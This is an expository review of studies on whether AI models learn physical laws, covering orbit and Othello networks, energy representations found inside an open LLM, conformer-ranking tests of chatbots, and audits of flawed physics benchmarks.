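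Rounding positions into bins even favoured fitting an ellipse over calculating forces. Calculating a force from positions requires measuring how far the path bends from a straight line between observations. In a week, the Earth's path bends by about 0.014 AU, almost exactly the width of one bin. Jupiter's bends 27 times less, which the rounding hides completely. A network could average out the rounding if it used hundreds of earlier positions, but not if it calculated forces from only the last few.

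Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks that had learned Othello from lists of moves. These networks predicted legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, although the board it drew had exactly the right set of legal moves. It seems to have kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. Still, after further training, a transformer that had learned from games could tell which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

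Networks that simulate other kinds of motion can evidently also make good short-term predictions without obeying a physical law, in this case conservation of energy. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) measured the energy of simulated systems in which it should stay constant. In trajectories from one type of network, the energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the correct ones, though the ratio is so large partly because the correct variation is close to zero.

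### The test on chatbots

The chatbots were OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the first half of 2025. Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune them, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. The prompt labeled the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force.

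Most of the predictions were poor. In the first version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, symbolic regression found a force proportional to *m*₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1/(*m*₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4, and none of these formulas contains the distance.

A model that tried the law of gravitation could have checked it quickly. In the example prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.00002908. Multiplying the outcome by the square of the planet's distance from the origin gives 0.0212. Three observations later, the planet has moved slightly, the outcome is 0.00002909 and the product is again 0.0212. If the product stays constant, the outcome at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), must be 0.0000323, which is 11 per cent higher. The model could then have tested the rule on the other known outcomes.

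But the formulas are weak evidence about what the models did. With only five solar systems, a formula that gives each system its own constant can fit quite well, and in at least two of them the true force changed by only a few per cent. The prompt also required the models to write out hundreds of values, so a model might have suspected an inverse-square law and still estimated most of the values by interpolation. GPT-5 usually recovered altered laws in *NewtonBench*, where the task was explicitly to find one. So the test is better evidence that the chatbots of early 2025 did not apply Newton's law unprompted than that they couldn't.

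Press coverage mixed up the two experiments. Despite its title, MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) mostly describes findings about small networks that were never trained on text. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that the chatbots had predicted the orbits accurately, although Vafa and colleagues never asked them to predict orbits.

### Changing how orbit networks learn

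Vafa told MIT that the question was whether AI had yet made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether it could. Two 2026 studies changed the training of small orbit-prediction networks to see what would help.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. Each of its 7,000 bins started with a random internal code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues applied a linear probe to the codes, which finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best matches a chosen quantity. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network can't calculate distances accurately without accurate coordinates, so the way this one handled coordinates may explain part of its trouble with forces.

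They then trained new networks on exact coordinates instead of bins, adding random noise so that small errors would not build up. When a network could use 100 earlier positions, a probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The networks with more positions predicted better, so training for accurate predictions pushed the networks towards Kepler's description rather than Newton's.

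Liu and colleagues found the near-perfect force signal using simpler data than Vafa and colleagues used. Every star had the same mass, whereas the stars in the original data ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. Two positions reveal where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star pulls, so a network limited to two positions can succeed only if the pull at a given distance never varies. Liu and colleagues also used only linear probes and did not fine-tune their networks on new tasks, so they did not test whether a network could apply the force it encoded.

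Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. Their networks had about 109 million parameters and trained on 100,000 orbits, 1 per cent of the original number. The researchers gave each network 25 correct forces per orbit and scored the direction of the other forces it predicted. A force that points the right way scores 1, and one at right angles to the correct direction scores 0. A network that used Newton's law would score 1, because the force always points at the star.

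The plain network averaged 0.337 and the best version averaged 0.544, about the score it would get if every arrow were 57 degrees off. The best version predicted positions relative to the star, and its training included an extra signal that linked each body's internal representation at one moment to its representation at the next. When the star's mass doubled, the best version's score fell to 0.413, compared with 0.271 for the plain network. These force results come from a single training run of each version, and the study did not test whether the size of the force depended correctly on mass.

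More accurate forecasts did not always follow physical laws more closely. Adding a component that handled the geometry between pairs of bodies cut the mean squared position error from 0.203 to 0.063 square AU. But angular momentum, a measure of orbital motion that should stay constant, drifted more when the component was included.

### Energy inside a language model

LLMs learn about motion from text as well as numbers, so the orbit networks may be a poor guide to them. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked inside Qwen3-14B, an open LLM from Alibaba, while it forecast the motion of three masses connected in a row by springs. The prompt described the system and listed between 32 and 512 past positions of each mass. The model then predicted the third mass's position over 32 more steps, while the researchers supplied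 the correct positions of the other two. Its errors shrank when the prompt listed more past positions.

The researchers recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next, just before it wrote each prediction. They then measured how closely each activation correlated with the system's kinetic energy, the energy of motion, and its potential energy, which the springs store. Some activations correlated closely with these energies, especially in the middle layers, although nobody had trained the model to track energy in this task. The correlations were stronger when the model was given more past positions, and in larger versions of the model, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

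A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It represents the activations as a sum of features, usually many more than there are activations. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero, so that ideally each one stands for one thing. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder isn't trained to predict a chosen quantity, so researchers inspect its features afterwards to see what they match. Song and colleagues trained 55 autoencoders on Qwen3-14B's activations. The correlations between the features and energy followed much the same pattern as before.

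Neither method shows that the model has a concept of energy. The energy of an oscillating spring is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so an activation that tracked amplitude would also correlate with energy. Any model that predicts the motion well has to track amplitude, whether or not it has a concept of energy.

The result for total energy also needs a stricter check for chance. Total energy stays constant within a trajectory, so the 20 successful trajectories in the analysis provide only 20 different values. Each layer has 5,120 activations, and if these also varied mainly from one trajectory to another, the best of them could reach a correlation of about 0.7 with 20 random numbers by luck. Song and colleagues found that random values correlated much less with the activations than energy did. But if they drew a new random value at every step, luck would produce a correlation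 of only about 0.15, so the test would be too easy to pass. Kinetic and potential energy change throughout each trajectory, so their correlations are better evidence.

### From correlation to use

Song and colleagues also examined whether the model used the energy signal. Using a method called gradient attribution, they calculated how much a slight change in each activation would alter the probability of the digits the model wrote. In successful forecasts, the activations that followed energy more closely also tended to influence the digits more, mostly in the middle layers. There was little of this pattern in failed forecasts or among activations that followed the mass's position.

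This is better evidence than correlation alone, but it is still indirect. The failed forecasts mostly collapsed to a nearly constant value, so they may differ from the successful ones in many ways. The main analysis also left out the most influential tenth of the activation groups to limit the effect of extreme values, though the researchers published a version that includes them. Gradients also estimate only the effect of a tiny change.

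The direct test is steering, which means changing the model's internal values and checking how its predictions change. If the model uses an internal value for energy, raising it by 21 per cent should make the predicted swing 10 per cent wider without changing how long each swing takes. Song and colleagues did not try this, because it is unclear how to build a steering direction for a quantity that varies continuously.

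Researchers have changed simulated motion by altering the internal activations of networks that are not chatbots. *Physics Steering* (2025) added a direction for swirling motion to the activations of Walrus, a large network trained on physics simulations, and created vortices in the simulated fluid. Adding another direction sped the simulation up or slowed it down. Directions found in one physical system also worked in others. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) pushed the activations of three video generators along a probe's direction and made a ball that would have rolled left roll right.

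An earlier study comes closer to identifying a method of calculation. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained small transformers to predict the motion of a single oscillating object. They then looked for several possible methods inside the networks, using two correlational tests and two causal ones. They concluded that the networks used the matrix exponential, a standard method that multiplies the current position and velocity by a fixed table of numbers to get the next ones. So a small network can learn a general procedure from trajectories alone, at least for one of the simplest systems in physics.

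*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that steering a model can produce the expected behaviour without recreating a state that the model naturally uses. Successful steering therefore doesn't reveal how the model normally produces that behaviour.

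## Ranking molecular shapes: a rule of thumb learned from text

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the numbers inside GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 private, so these models can't be steered from outside. But outsiders can work out which rule a model follows by asking questions on which that rule gives the wrong answer. In *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) did this with the shapes of molecules. They conclude that LLMs learn some real physics from text, but mainly the parts that scientists describe in precise words.

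### One molecule, many shapes

Most single bonds in a molecule can rotate, so the same atoms, joined in the same way, can take many shapes, called conformers. Conformers with lower energy are more stable. The usual unit for this energy is the kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). At room temperature, a conformer that is 2 kcal/mol lower than another is about 29 times as common, other things being equal.

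*Conformer selection*, a guide from the AI company InstaDeep, attributes the energy differences to strain and to interactions between atoms of the same molecule. The best-known of these interactions is the hydrogen bond, in which a slightly positive hydrogen atom attached to oxygen or nitrogen attracts another oxygen or nitrogen atom nearby. A hydrogen bond within a molecule holds it in a folded shape and typically lowers its energy by a few kcal/mol.

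Strain is the energy cost of an awkward shape. Ethane, which has two carbon atoms with three hydrogens on each, shows the kind that comes from twisting a bond. Seen end-on, ethane is most stable when the front hydrogens sit in the gaps between the back ones, and least stable when they line up. Its torsional strain, in kcal/mol, is roughly

*E* = 1.5 × (1 + cos 3φ)

where φ is the angle between a front hydrogen and the nearest one behind. At 60 degrees the strain is zero, and at 0 degrees it is 3. Rings add further strain, because closing a ring can force bonds into angles they would not otherwise take.

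A hydrogen bond is a single contact that a chemist can point to, whereas strain is spread over the whole molecule. Finding the total strain means adding up many small contributions.

### The ranking test

Semakin and colleagues asked 28 LLMs to rank 30 shapes of a molecule from most to least stable. They did this for 27 small organic molecules (810 shapes in total) between late July and mid-September 2026. The models saw each shape only as a list of atoms with three coordinates each, to eight decimal places. The models were not told the molecule's name and could not run code or search the web. Each model ranked each molecule's shapes three times, with the shapes listed in a different order each time, and had to write its reasoning before its ranking.

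The reference energies came from a quantum-mechanical calculation. On ten of the molecules, a more accurate method put every pair of shapes at least 2 kcal/mol apart in the same order. The score therefore uses only such pairs, 3,802 in all. If *C* is the number of pairs a model puts in the right order and *D* the number it puts in the wrong order, the score is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0 on average, and a completely reversed one scores −1. A score of τ means that the model ordered (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly, so a score of 0.5 means three pairs in four.

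The table compares some of the models with three force fields and with the simple rule of picking the shape with more hydrogen bonds. A force field is a set of formulas for adding up the energies of a molecule's bonds, angles, twists and attractions.

| Method | Score, all pairs | Pairs in the right order | Score, pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFF94 (force field, 1996) | 0.93 | 97% | 0.93 |
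| GFN-FF (force field, 2020) | 0.72 | 86% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 0.67 | 84% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.61 | 81% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.30 | 65% | 0.19 |
| UFF (force field, 1992) | 0.23 | 62% | 0.42 |
| Counting hydrogen bonds | 0.16 | 58% | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (September 2024) | 0.00 | 50% | 0.01 |

The only 2024 model tested was Qwen 2.5 32B, a small open model, so we can infer little from the test about that year's best models. But OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from the first half of 2025, also scored below 0.1. Scores have improved a lot since then.

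UFF is a weak baseline because the version in the test has no term for electrical attraction, so it misses hydrogen bonds altogether. MMFF94 had an advantage over the models because the researchers specified which atoms were bonded. GFN-FF is the fairest comparison because, like the models, it had to work out the bonds from the coordinates. The averages also don't show how uneven the models were. GPT-6 Astra's score varied between molecules more than three times as much as MMFF94's.

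The models may have seen some of the answers in training, since 25 of the 27 molecules came from a public database that lists energies. The other two had no shapes in any public data. Semakin and colleagues rotated every shape, which changes all its coordinates but not its energy. They also asked 13 models to recall or estimate the energy of one shape of each public molecule. The estimates were poor and only weakly related to how well a model ranked shapes.

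### More hydrogen bonds, more stable

In 805 of the 3,802 pairs, one shape has more hydrogen bonds than the other. The shape with more bonds is the more stable one in 715 of these pairs, or 89 per cent, and the less stable one in the other 90. A rule that always chooses the shape with more bonds can't rank the remaining 2,997 pairs. Its overall score, the number of correct rankings minus incorrect ones divided by all pairs, is therefore only (715 − 90)/3,802, or 0.16.

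GPT-5 was the first model to order nearly all of the 715 pairs correctly, and many later models did the same, beating even MMFF94. On the 90 pairs where the rule fails, the same models ordered nearly all of them wrongly, and models that did better on the 715 tended to get more of the 90 wrong. GPT-6 Astra had the best combination of the two scores, but it still scored −0.72 on the 90, which means it chose the wrong shape in about 86 per cent of them.

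The models were evidently following a heuristic, as the 2024 models did when they judged pulley systems by the number of pulleys. The heuristic here is much better, because it uses a real physical effect and is right nine times in ten. GPT-6 Astra gained little by departing from it. Even if it correctly ordered all 715 pairs that follow the rule, its 14 per cent accuracy on the 90 exceptions would bring it to only 90 per cent overall, against 89 per cent for the rule alone.

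Counting hydrogen bonds does not account for GPT-6 Astra's overall score, though. On the 2,997 pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, where the rule gives no ranking, the model ordered 83 per cent correctly, the same share as GFN-FF. GPT-5 ordered about 60 per cent correctly.

### An effect recognised but not weighed

Suppose a ring of six carbon atoms carries two OH groups and one side group, and can flip between two shapes. In one shape, the OH groups are close enough to form a hydrogen bond, but the side group stands upright and crowds the hydrogen atoms near it. In this example, the hydrogen bond would stabilize that shape by 3 kcal/mol, after subtracting the strain energy from crowding the OH groups.

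If the side group is a methyl group, which has one carbon atom, standing upright raises the molecule's energy by about 1.7 kcal/mol, and the shape with the hydrogen bond is more stable by 1.3 kcal/mol. If it is a tert-butyl group, a bulky cluster of four carbon atoms, standing upright raises the energy by about 5 kcal/mol, and the shape with the hydrogen bond is less stable by 2 kcal/mol.

In both molecules, a hydrogen bond competes with crowding, and the more stable shape depends on whether the crowding raises the energy by more or less than 3 kcal/mol. A model that accounted for the tert-butyl group's crowding but estimated it at less than three-fifths of its true size would still choose the wrong shape.

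The models did mention strain in their explanations, but this is weak evidence that they noticed it, because the prompt suggested looking at "ring strain" and "eclipsing interactions" (between atoms lined up as in ethane's least stable shape). How often a model mentioned strain was unrelated to how well it ranked the shapes. In the 90 pairs where something outweighs the hydrogen bond, the models still nearly always chose the shape with the bond. They seem to know that strain matters but give it too little weight, much as models in Zhang's Decay World predicted that a flywheel would slow down but not by how much.

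### How much the 90 pairs prove

Semakin and colleagues chose the 90 pairs because the rule fails on them, so anyone who followed it would score −1. But the rule is right 89 per cent of the time overall, so following it is sensible for a model that can count hydrogen bonds but can't reliably estimate anything else. The −0.72 therefore shows that GPT-6 Astra rarely estimated the opposing effects well enough to override the count, not that it treats hydrogen bonds as always decisive.

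The 90 pairs probably also include fewer than 90 independent cases. One badly strained shape with a hydrogen bond can appear in up to 29 pairs, one for each of the other shapes of the same molecule, so ten pairs may all test the same misjudgement. The researchers also identified hydrogen bonds by distance and angle, and slightly different limits would move some pairs between the groups.

These pairs are hard for physics-based methods too. GFN-FF, which includes strain, weighs the two effects imprecisely and gets about half of the pairs right, close to random. This weakens the contrast between language models and physics, but the language models still get far fewer right. They consistently favor one effect, which suggests a bias as well as a lack of precision.

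### Words or arithmetic

Semakin and colleagues attribute the bias to what people have written. Chemists have a name and a typical value for the hydrogen bond. They also have names for many kinds of strain, but no equally simple description of their total effect. The researchers compare this to linguistic relativity, the idea that the language people speak shapes how they think.

The evidence comes from the models' explanations. On pairs of shapes with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, GPT-5 scored near zero for molecules where its explanations seldom mentioned hydrogen bonds and about 0.5 for those where they mentioned them most. Many mid-ranking models showed the same pattern. The weakest models ranked shapes badly however often they used the term, so using it does not by itself improve the ranking.

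But the molecules differ in structure as well as in the words models use about them. Those with the most mentions are mostly open chains with several oxygen or nitrogen atoms, while those with few mentions include strained rings. A chain's energy may depend largely on one or two contacts, while a ring's may depend on many small distortions. If so, rings would be harder for any solver to rank by hand, whatever text it had learned from.

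When Semakin and colleagues removed the chemical terms from the prompt, Muse Glimmer 30B, a small open model from Meta, mentioned hydrogen bonds less often but ranked about as well, scoring 0.26 without the terms and 0.20 with them. They take this as a sign that the pattern they found does not depend on the prompt. The result also suggests that, at least in this model, writing about hydrogen bonds accompanies good rankings but does not cause them. Semakin and colleagues call the written explanations an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its ranking.

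A rival explanation is that strain is hard to work out from coordinates. To check for a hydrogen bond, a model needs one distance. If a hydrogen atom is at (1.20, 0.40, −0.30) and an oxygen atom is at (2.60, 1.50, 0.40), with coordinates in ångströms, the distance is √(1.40² + 1.10² + 0.70²), or 1.91 Å, a typical length for a hydrogen bond. To find how far a bond is twisted, the model must calculate the angle between two planes defined by the positions of four atoms. Ranking 30 shapes of a molecule with four bonds that can rotate requires 120 such angles, and each must then be converted into an energy.

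Digits are also an awkward format for positions. *Nahual* (2026), which proposes a model that handles text and atoms together, argues that writing a structure as digits loses the continuity and order of space. For example, the coordinates 1.999 and 2.001 are almost the same place but differ in every digit. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that when Qwen3 30B received atoms and their coordinates, its internal representations were close to noise.

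The strongest models can clearly find hydrogen bonds in the digits, since they could not otherwise have ordered nearly all of the 715 pairs. Whether they can also read off every twist is unknown. Longer reasoning seems to help. Qwen 3.8 27B wrote four times as much reasoning as the older Qwen 3.6 27B, which is nominally the same size, and scored 0.31 overall compared with 0.12. Models can handle geometry better still with code tools. In *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used them to build acceptable three-dimensional structures for 85 per cent of 300 molecules, and Claude Opus 5 did so for 65 per cent. However, building a valid shape is a different task from judging its energy.

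MMFF94 is a problem for the explanation from language. Its equations have been in print since 1996 and include strain, so scientific writing does contain a precise account of what the separate distortions add up to. But the equations are too long to work through in one's head, so models may favor the hydrogen-bond rule because it is easier to apply, rather than because chemists write about it more.

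Systems trained on molecular data have a similar weakness. *3DCS* (Wang and colleagues) tested modern learned representations of molecules and found them very sensitive to changes of shape but poorly aligned with energy. If models trained on structures instead of sentences also struggle to judge energy, human language can't be the only cause.

A tester could compare the two explanations by giving the models the twist angles directly. Chemists often write a structure as a Z-matrix, which places each atom by its distance, angle and twist relative to earlier atoms. *High Quality Prediction of Molecular Geometries with Help from Fine-Tuning* found that Z-matrices worked better than coordinates for LLMs given extra training on molecular shapes. If GPT-6 Astra's −0.72 rose sharply with Z-matrices, the main obstacle was reading the twists from coordinates. If it barely changed, the model probably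 doesn't know how much energy each twist adds.

### Whether the pattern extends beyond molecules

Semakin and colleagues conclude that language models' physical understanding in general inherits the "blind spots of human scientific discourse". Their direct evidence comes from 27 small organic molecules, so the wider claim depends on whether similar failures turn up elsewhere.

In other areas of chemistry, models have misapplied rules of thumb. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that had to rank some benzene compounds. Benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms, and a group already attached to it affects where the next one attaches. Most groups that slow this reaction direct the next group to the position two places away. The model applied this rule to all such groups and overlooked the halogens, such as chlorine, which slow the reaction but direct the next group to the neighbouring and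 opposite positions. A worked example about a different reaction had misled the model because it shared a phrase with the question. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often predict products from memorised patterns of named reactions and frequently fail when the conditions change.

These errors fit the claim that models learn the rules people write down more readily than the exceptions, but they also fit the simpler claim that a model uses whatever rule it has when it can't work out the answer. *From Answers to States* (2026) checked chemical reasoning step by step and attributed many failures to poor grounding, meaning that models did not connect what they knew to the particular molecule. When models had to decide whether two text codes describe the same molecule, they gave the right answer 86.9 per cent of the time,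 but all their intermediate statements were right in only 29.9 per cent of cases.

*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) comes closer to testing the influence of published writing, because some of its questions rely on private laboratory results. Leading models did reasonably well on basic questions about small molecules but struggled to predict reaction outcomes. Predicting reactions is also harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publication.

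A similar gap appears outside science. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and LLMs represent about 4,400 words. The models matched people on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not on those that do. Language seems to convey some aspects of a concept better than others. But people don't know molecular strain through their senses, so the two gaps may have different causes.

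The engineering tests are the strongest reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 of Yang and Wang's problems in which two effects interact and the textbook shortcut for either one fails, so it can weigh competing effects when each has a formula short enough to work through. This fits Semakin and colleagues' account, since engineers have written those formulas down, but it fits equally well with the view that the model falls back on a rule of thumb when the full calculation is too long. An effect that is easy to calculate but seldom written about would distinguish these explanations, but the molecules in this test don't include one.

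## University and research-level physics problems

GPT-6 Astra did well on engineering problems with formulas short enough to work through, and most university physics problems have similarly short formulas. In the current results of *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, the model answers 90.4 per cent of 602 test questions correctly. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, answers 88.5 per cent, so the benchmark no longer separates the two by much.

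Scores on harder benchmarks were much lower. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 32.3 per cent on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges. The model averaged 47.3 per cent on HLE-Physics, the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. These scores did not match the experience of physicists who had found the models strong in their own work. In September 2026, physicists at Yale and elsewhere published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit of six benchmarks that checked how many of the apparent errors were really the models' mistakes.

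### Whose mistake was it?

Three of the benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, take their questions mostly from existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote the questions in the other three, HLE-Physics, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter. The audit covered text questions with a definite final answer. A reviewer decided whether the model had got a question wrong, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its reference answer was faulty.

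One PHYBench question shows how a grader can go wrong. Three identical balls of weight *P* sit on a smooth table, touching one another, with a rope tied round them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball of the same weight rests on top. What is the tension in the rope? The top ball presses on each lower ball with a force of *P*/√6, of which *P*/(3√2) acts horizontally and pushes the lower ball outwards. The rope bends through 120 degrees as it passes round each ball, so it pulls the ball inwards with √3 times its tension. Balancing the two gives

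*T* = *P* / (3√6)

or about 0.136*P*. GPT-5.6-Sol gave exactly this answer. The reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same number, as anyone can check by multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6. But PHYBench's grader compares the structure of the two formulas, and it gave the model no marks.

In other cases the question or its reference answer was at fault. One PRISM-Physics question asks whether an electron took 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds to travel from emission to detection, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question did not give enough information to tell. Yang and Wang hoped for this kind of reply when they gave models impossible engineering problems, but the reference answer here was 33 nanoseconds. An HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Such quantities are never negative, yet the reference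 answer was −√2. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

The reviewers examined 152 answers that graders had rejected in the three benchmarks built from public sources. They attributed 91 of the rejections to grader errors, 57 to errors in the question or its reference answer, and four to errors by the model. In HLE-Physics, they attributed eight of 98 rejections to errors by the model. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over repeated attempts, before and after the audit.

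| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

### How much of the rise is real

The scores before and after the review cover different questions, and on HLE-Physics this accounts for nearly all of the rise. Reviewers there checked only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed in every one of up to five attempts, and removed 86 of them as flawed. The model's score rose from 47.3 per cent on 202 questions to 78.7 per cent on 116, but its number of right answers did not increase, with about 96 before and 91 after.

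The 116 remaining questions also favour GPT-5.6-Sol, because the benchmark's own grader had already accepted its answer to 104 of them at least once. So it means little that the model solved 91 per cent of them at least once in four new attempts. Its average of 78.7 per cent is more informative, because it shows that the model still failed about one attempt in five on a set of questions it could mostly solve.

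On the four benchmarks where reviewers saw only rejected answers, they could not find wrong answers that a grader had accepted. A faulty answer key can match a wrong answer, and a model can guess correctly on a multiple-choice question. The review could therefore lower the model's error count but not raise it. The unchecked questions probably also contain flaws, since experts who checked everything on CMT-Benchmark found faults in 30 of its 50 questions.

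CMT-Benchmark gives the best evidence that the old scores were too low. The auditors repaired 29 questions, dropped only one, and used the same grader before and after, and the model's average rose from about 30 right answers to 43. On PRISM-Physics, the average rose from 13 right answers to 70, which is also far too large a change to come from dropping questions. Most of that increase came from using a grader that could recognise equivalent formulas.

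The reviewers had to judge case by case whether repairing a question made it easier. One CritPt challenge is to find the lowest energy of a grid of interacting spins with an interaction strength of 1. It does not specify whether the formula uses spin operators or Pauli matrices, which are twice as large. Each term in the energy multiplies two of them, so the energies differ by a factor of four. The repaired version specifies the convention, which does not make the calculation any easier.

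CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers solved the challenges themselves and compared the model's answers with their own. They had experts for only 56 of the 70 challenges. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 per cent on those 56 before the reviewers repaired any questions, so most of the gap from 32.3 per cent came from the way the answers were obtained and marked. The 14 missing challenges cannot explain the gap, because the model would still have scored 66 per cent on the full set if it had failed all of them.

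A more serious worry is that each CritPt answer came from a single reviewer, who could use AI tools. If the tool and the tested model made the same mistake, the audit would have marked the wrong answer correct. Anthropic separately corrected 31 CritPt problem statements and reported that Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4 per cent. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, that result is consistent with the Yale audit but not directly comparable, because the model, questions and judge were different.

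For the four benchmarks where only rejected answers were reviewed, the reviewers were doctoral students who could see a preliminary review written by an AI. Two of them reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed about 56. In 34 of these disagreements, one reviewer attributed the rejection to the grader and the other to the question, so neither thought the model was at fault. In the other 22, one of the two thought it was. After a third opinion on every dispute, the final count was 12 model errors out of 250. If all 22 disputes had been counted as model errors, the total would have been at most 34, or 14 per cent. The corrected percentages are therefore rough, but the main finding, that most of the rejected answers were not the model's mistakes, holds up.

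### The questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still missed

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed 45 of the 462 questions in at least three of four attempts. Nineteen of these came from HLE-Physics. The auditors describe several ways the model failed, with examples, but do not say how many of the 45 questions each one accounts for.

GPT-5.6-Sol sometimes did the physics correctly and then answered a different question. One HLE-Physics item is about vacuum diagrams, drawings that physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory. Each diagram has a whole number called a symmetry factor. The model correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, 192, but the model added their reciprocals and got 35/384, or about 0.09. Physicists normally divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so adding reciprocals is the usual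 practice, which may explain the error. In a PHYBench problem about light passing through two slits, the model used a wavelength in all four attempts despite an instruction to leave it out.

The model also drew conclusions that held in most of the allowed cases but not all. A CMT-Benchmark question describes electrons that hop between the sites of a crystal and allows the hopping rate to be zero. In all four attempts, the model accepted the claim that the system is a superconductor. With no hopping, the electrons may still form pairs, but they cannot move from site to site, so no current flows.

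Other errors came from applying a correct principle where its conditions fail, as when ChatGPT used the formula for a load at the tip of a beam on a load at its middle. One such error was on a question about a projectile that explodes in flight. The explosion is an internal force, so the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path. If the fragments land together, the average of their landing points is where the projectile would have landed. The error is to assume this when they land at different times.

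Suppose a shell 20 metres up is moving horizontally at 10 metres per second when it splits into equal halves. One half gains 15 metres per second upwards and the other 15 downwards. Taking *g* as 10, the unbroken shell would have landed after 2 seconds, 20 metres further on. The lower half lands after 1 second, 10 metres on, and the upper half after 4 seconds, 40 metres on. The average distance is 25 metres rather than 20 because, once the lower half lands, the ground holds it still and the centre of mass no longer follows the original path. GPT-5.6-Sol failed to account for the difference in landing times in all four attempts.

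In each of these failures, the model had the relevant physics knowledge but did not check whether its result answered the question, covered every case, or met the conditions of the principle it had used.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

Correcting a published benchmark does not remove contamination. To avoid it, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, asked colleagues for unpublished results. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) released the resulting test in October in *TheoPhysEval*. It has 50 problems from across theoretical physics, on topics ranging from the growth of microbes to black holes. A leading specialist working without AI would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem.

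Some contributors took problems from their private notes. More often, contributors changed part of a calculation from one of their recent papers, such as the number of dimensions, so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. Every problem has an answer that a program can check, usually a string of digits or a set of whole numbers.

One of the easier problems involves two models of a microbe whose numbers fluctuate at random. Abundance has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in both models, but they differ in how crowding limits growth. The task is to find how many times larger a sample must be under the second model to have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one cell. In the first model, abundance follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that a sample of volume *V* is empty is 1/(1 + *V*), and the required volume is 19. In the second, the population spends more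 time close to zero, so samples are empty more often and the required volume is about 61, which is 3.2 times as large. All five AI agents in the study got the answer right.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once with web access and once without. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each agent solved.

| Agent's model | With web access | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
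| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The answers were not public, so the models should not have been able to recall them, but some contributors had used AI tools to work out their own solutions, so the researchers can't rule out leaks. The methods were public, and web access made little difference, which suggests that the strongest models have memorised much of the research literature, including formulas that a human specialist would have to look up. But a memorised formula is not enough for most of these problems, because the contributors had changed the conditions that the formula depends on.

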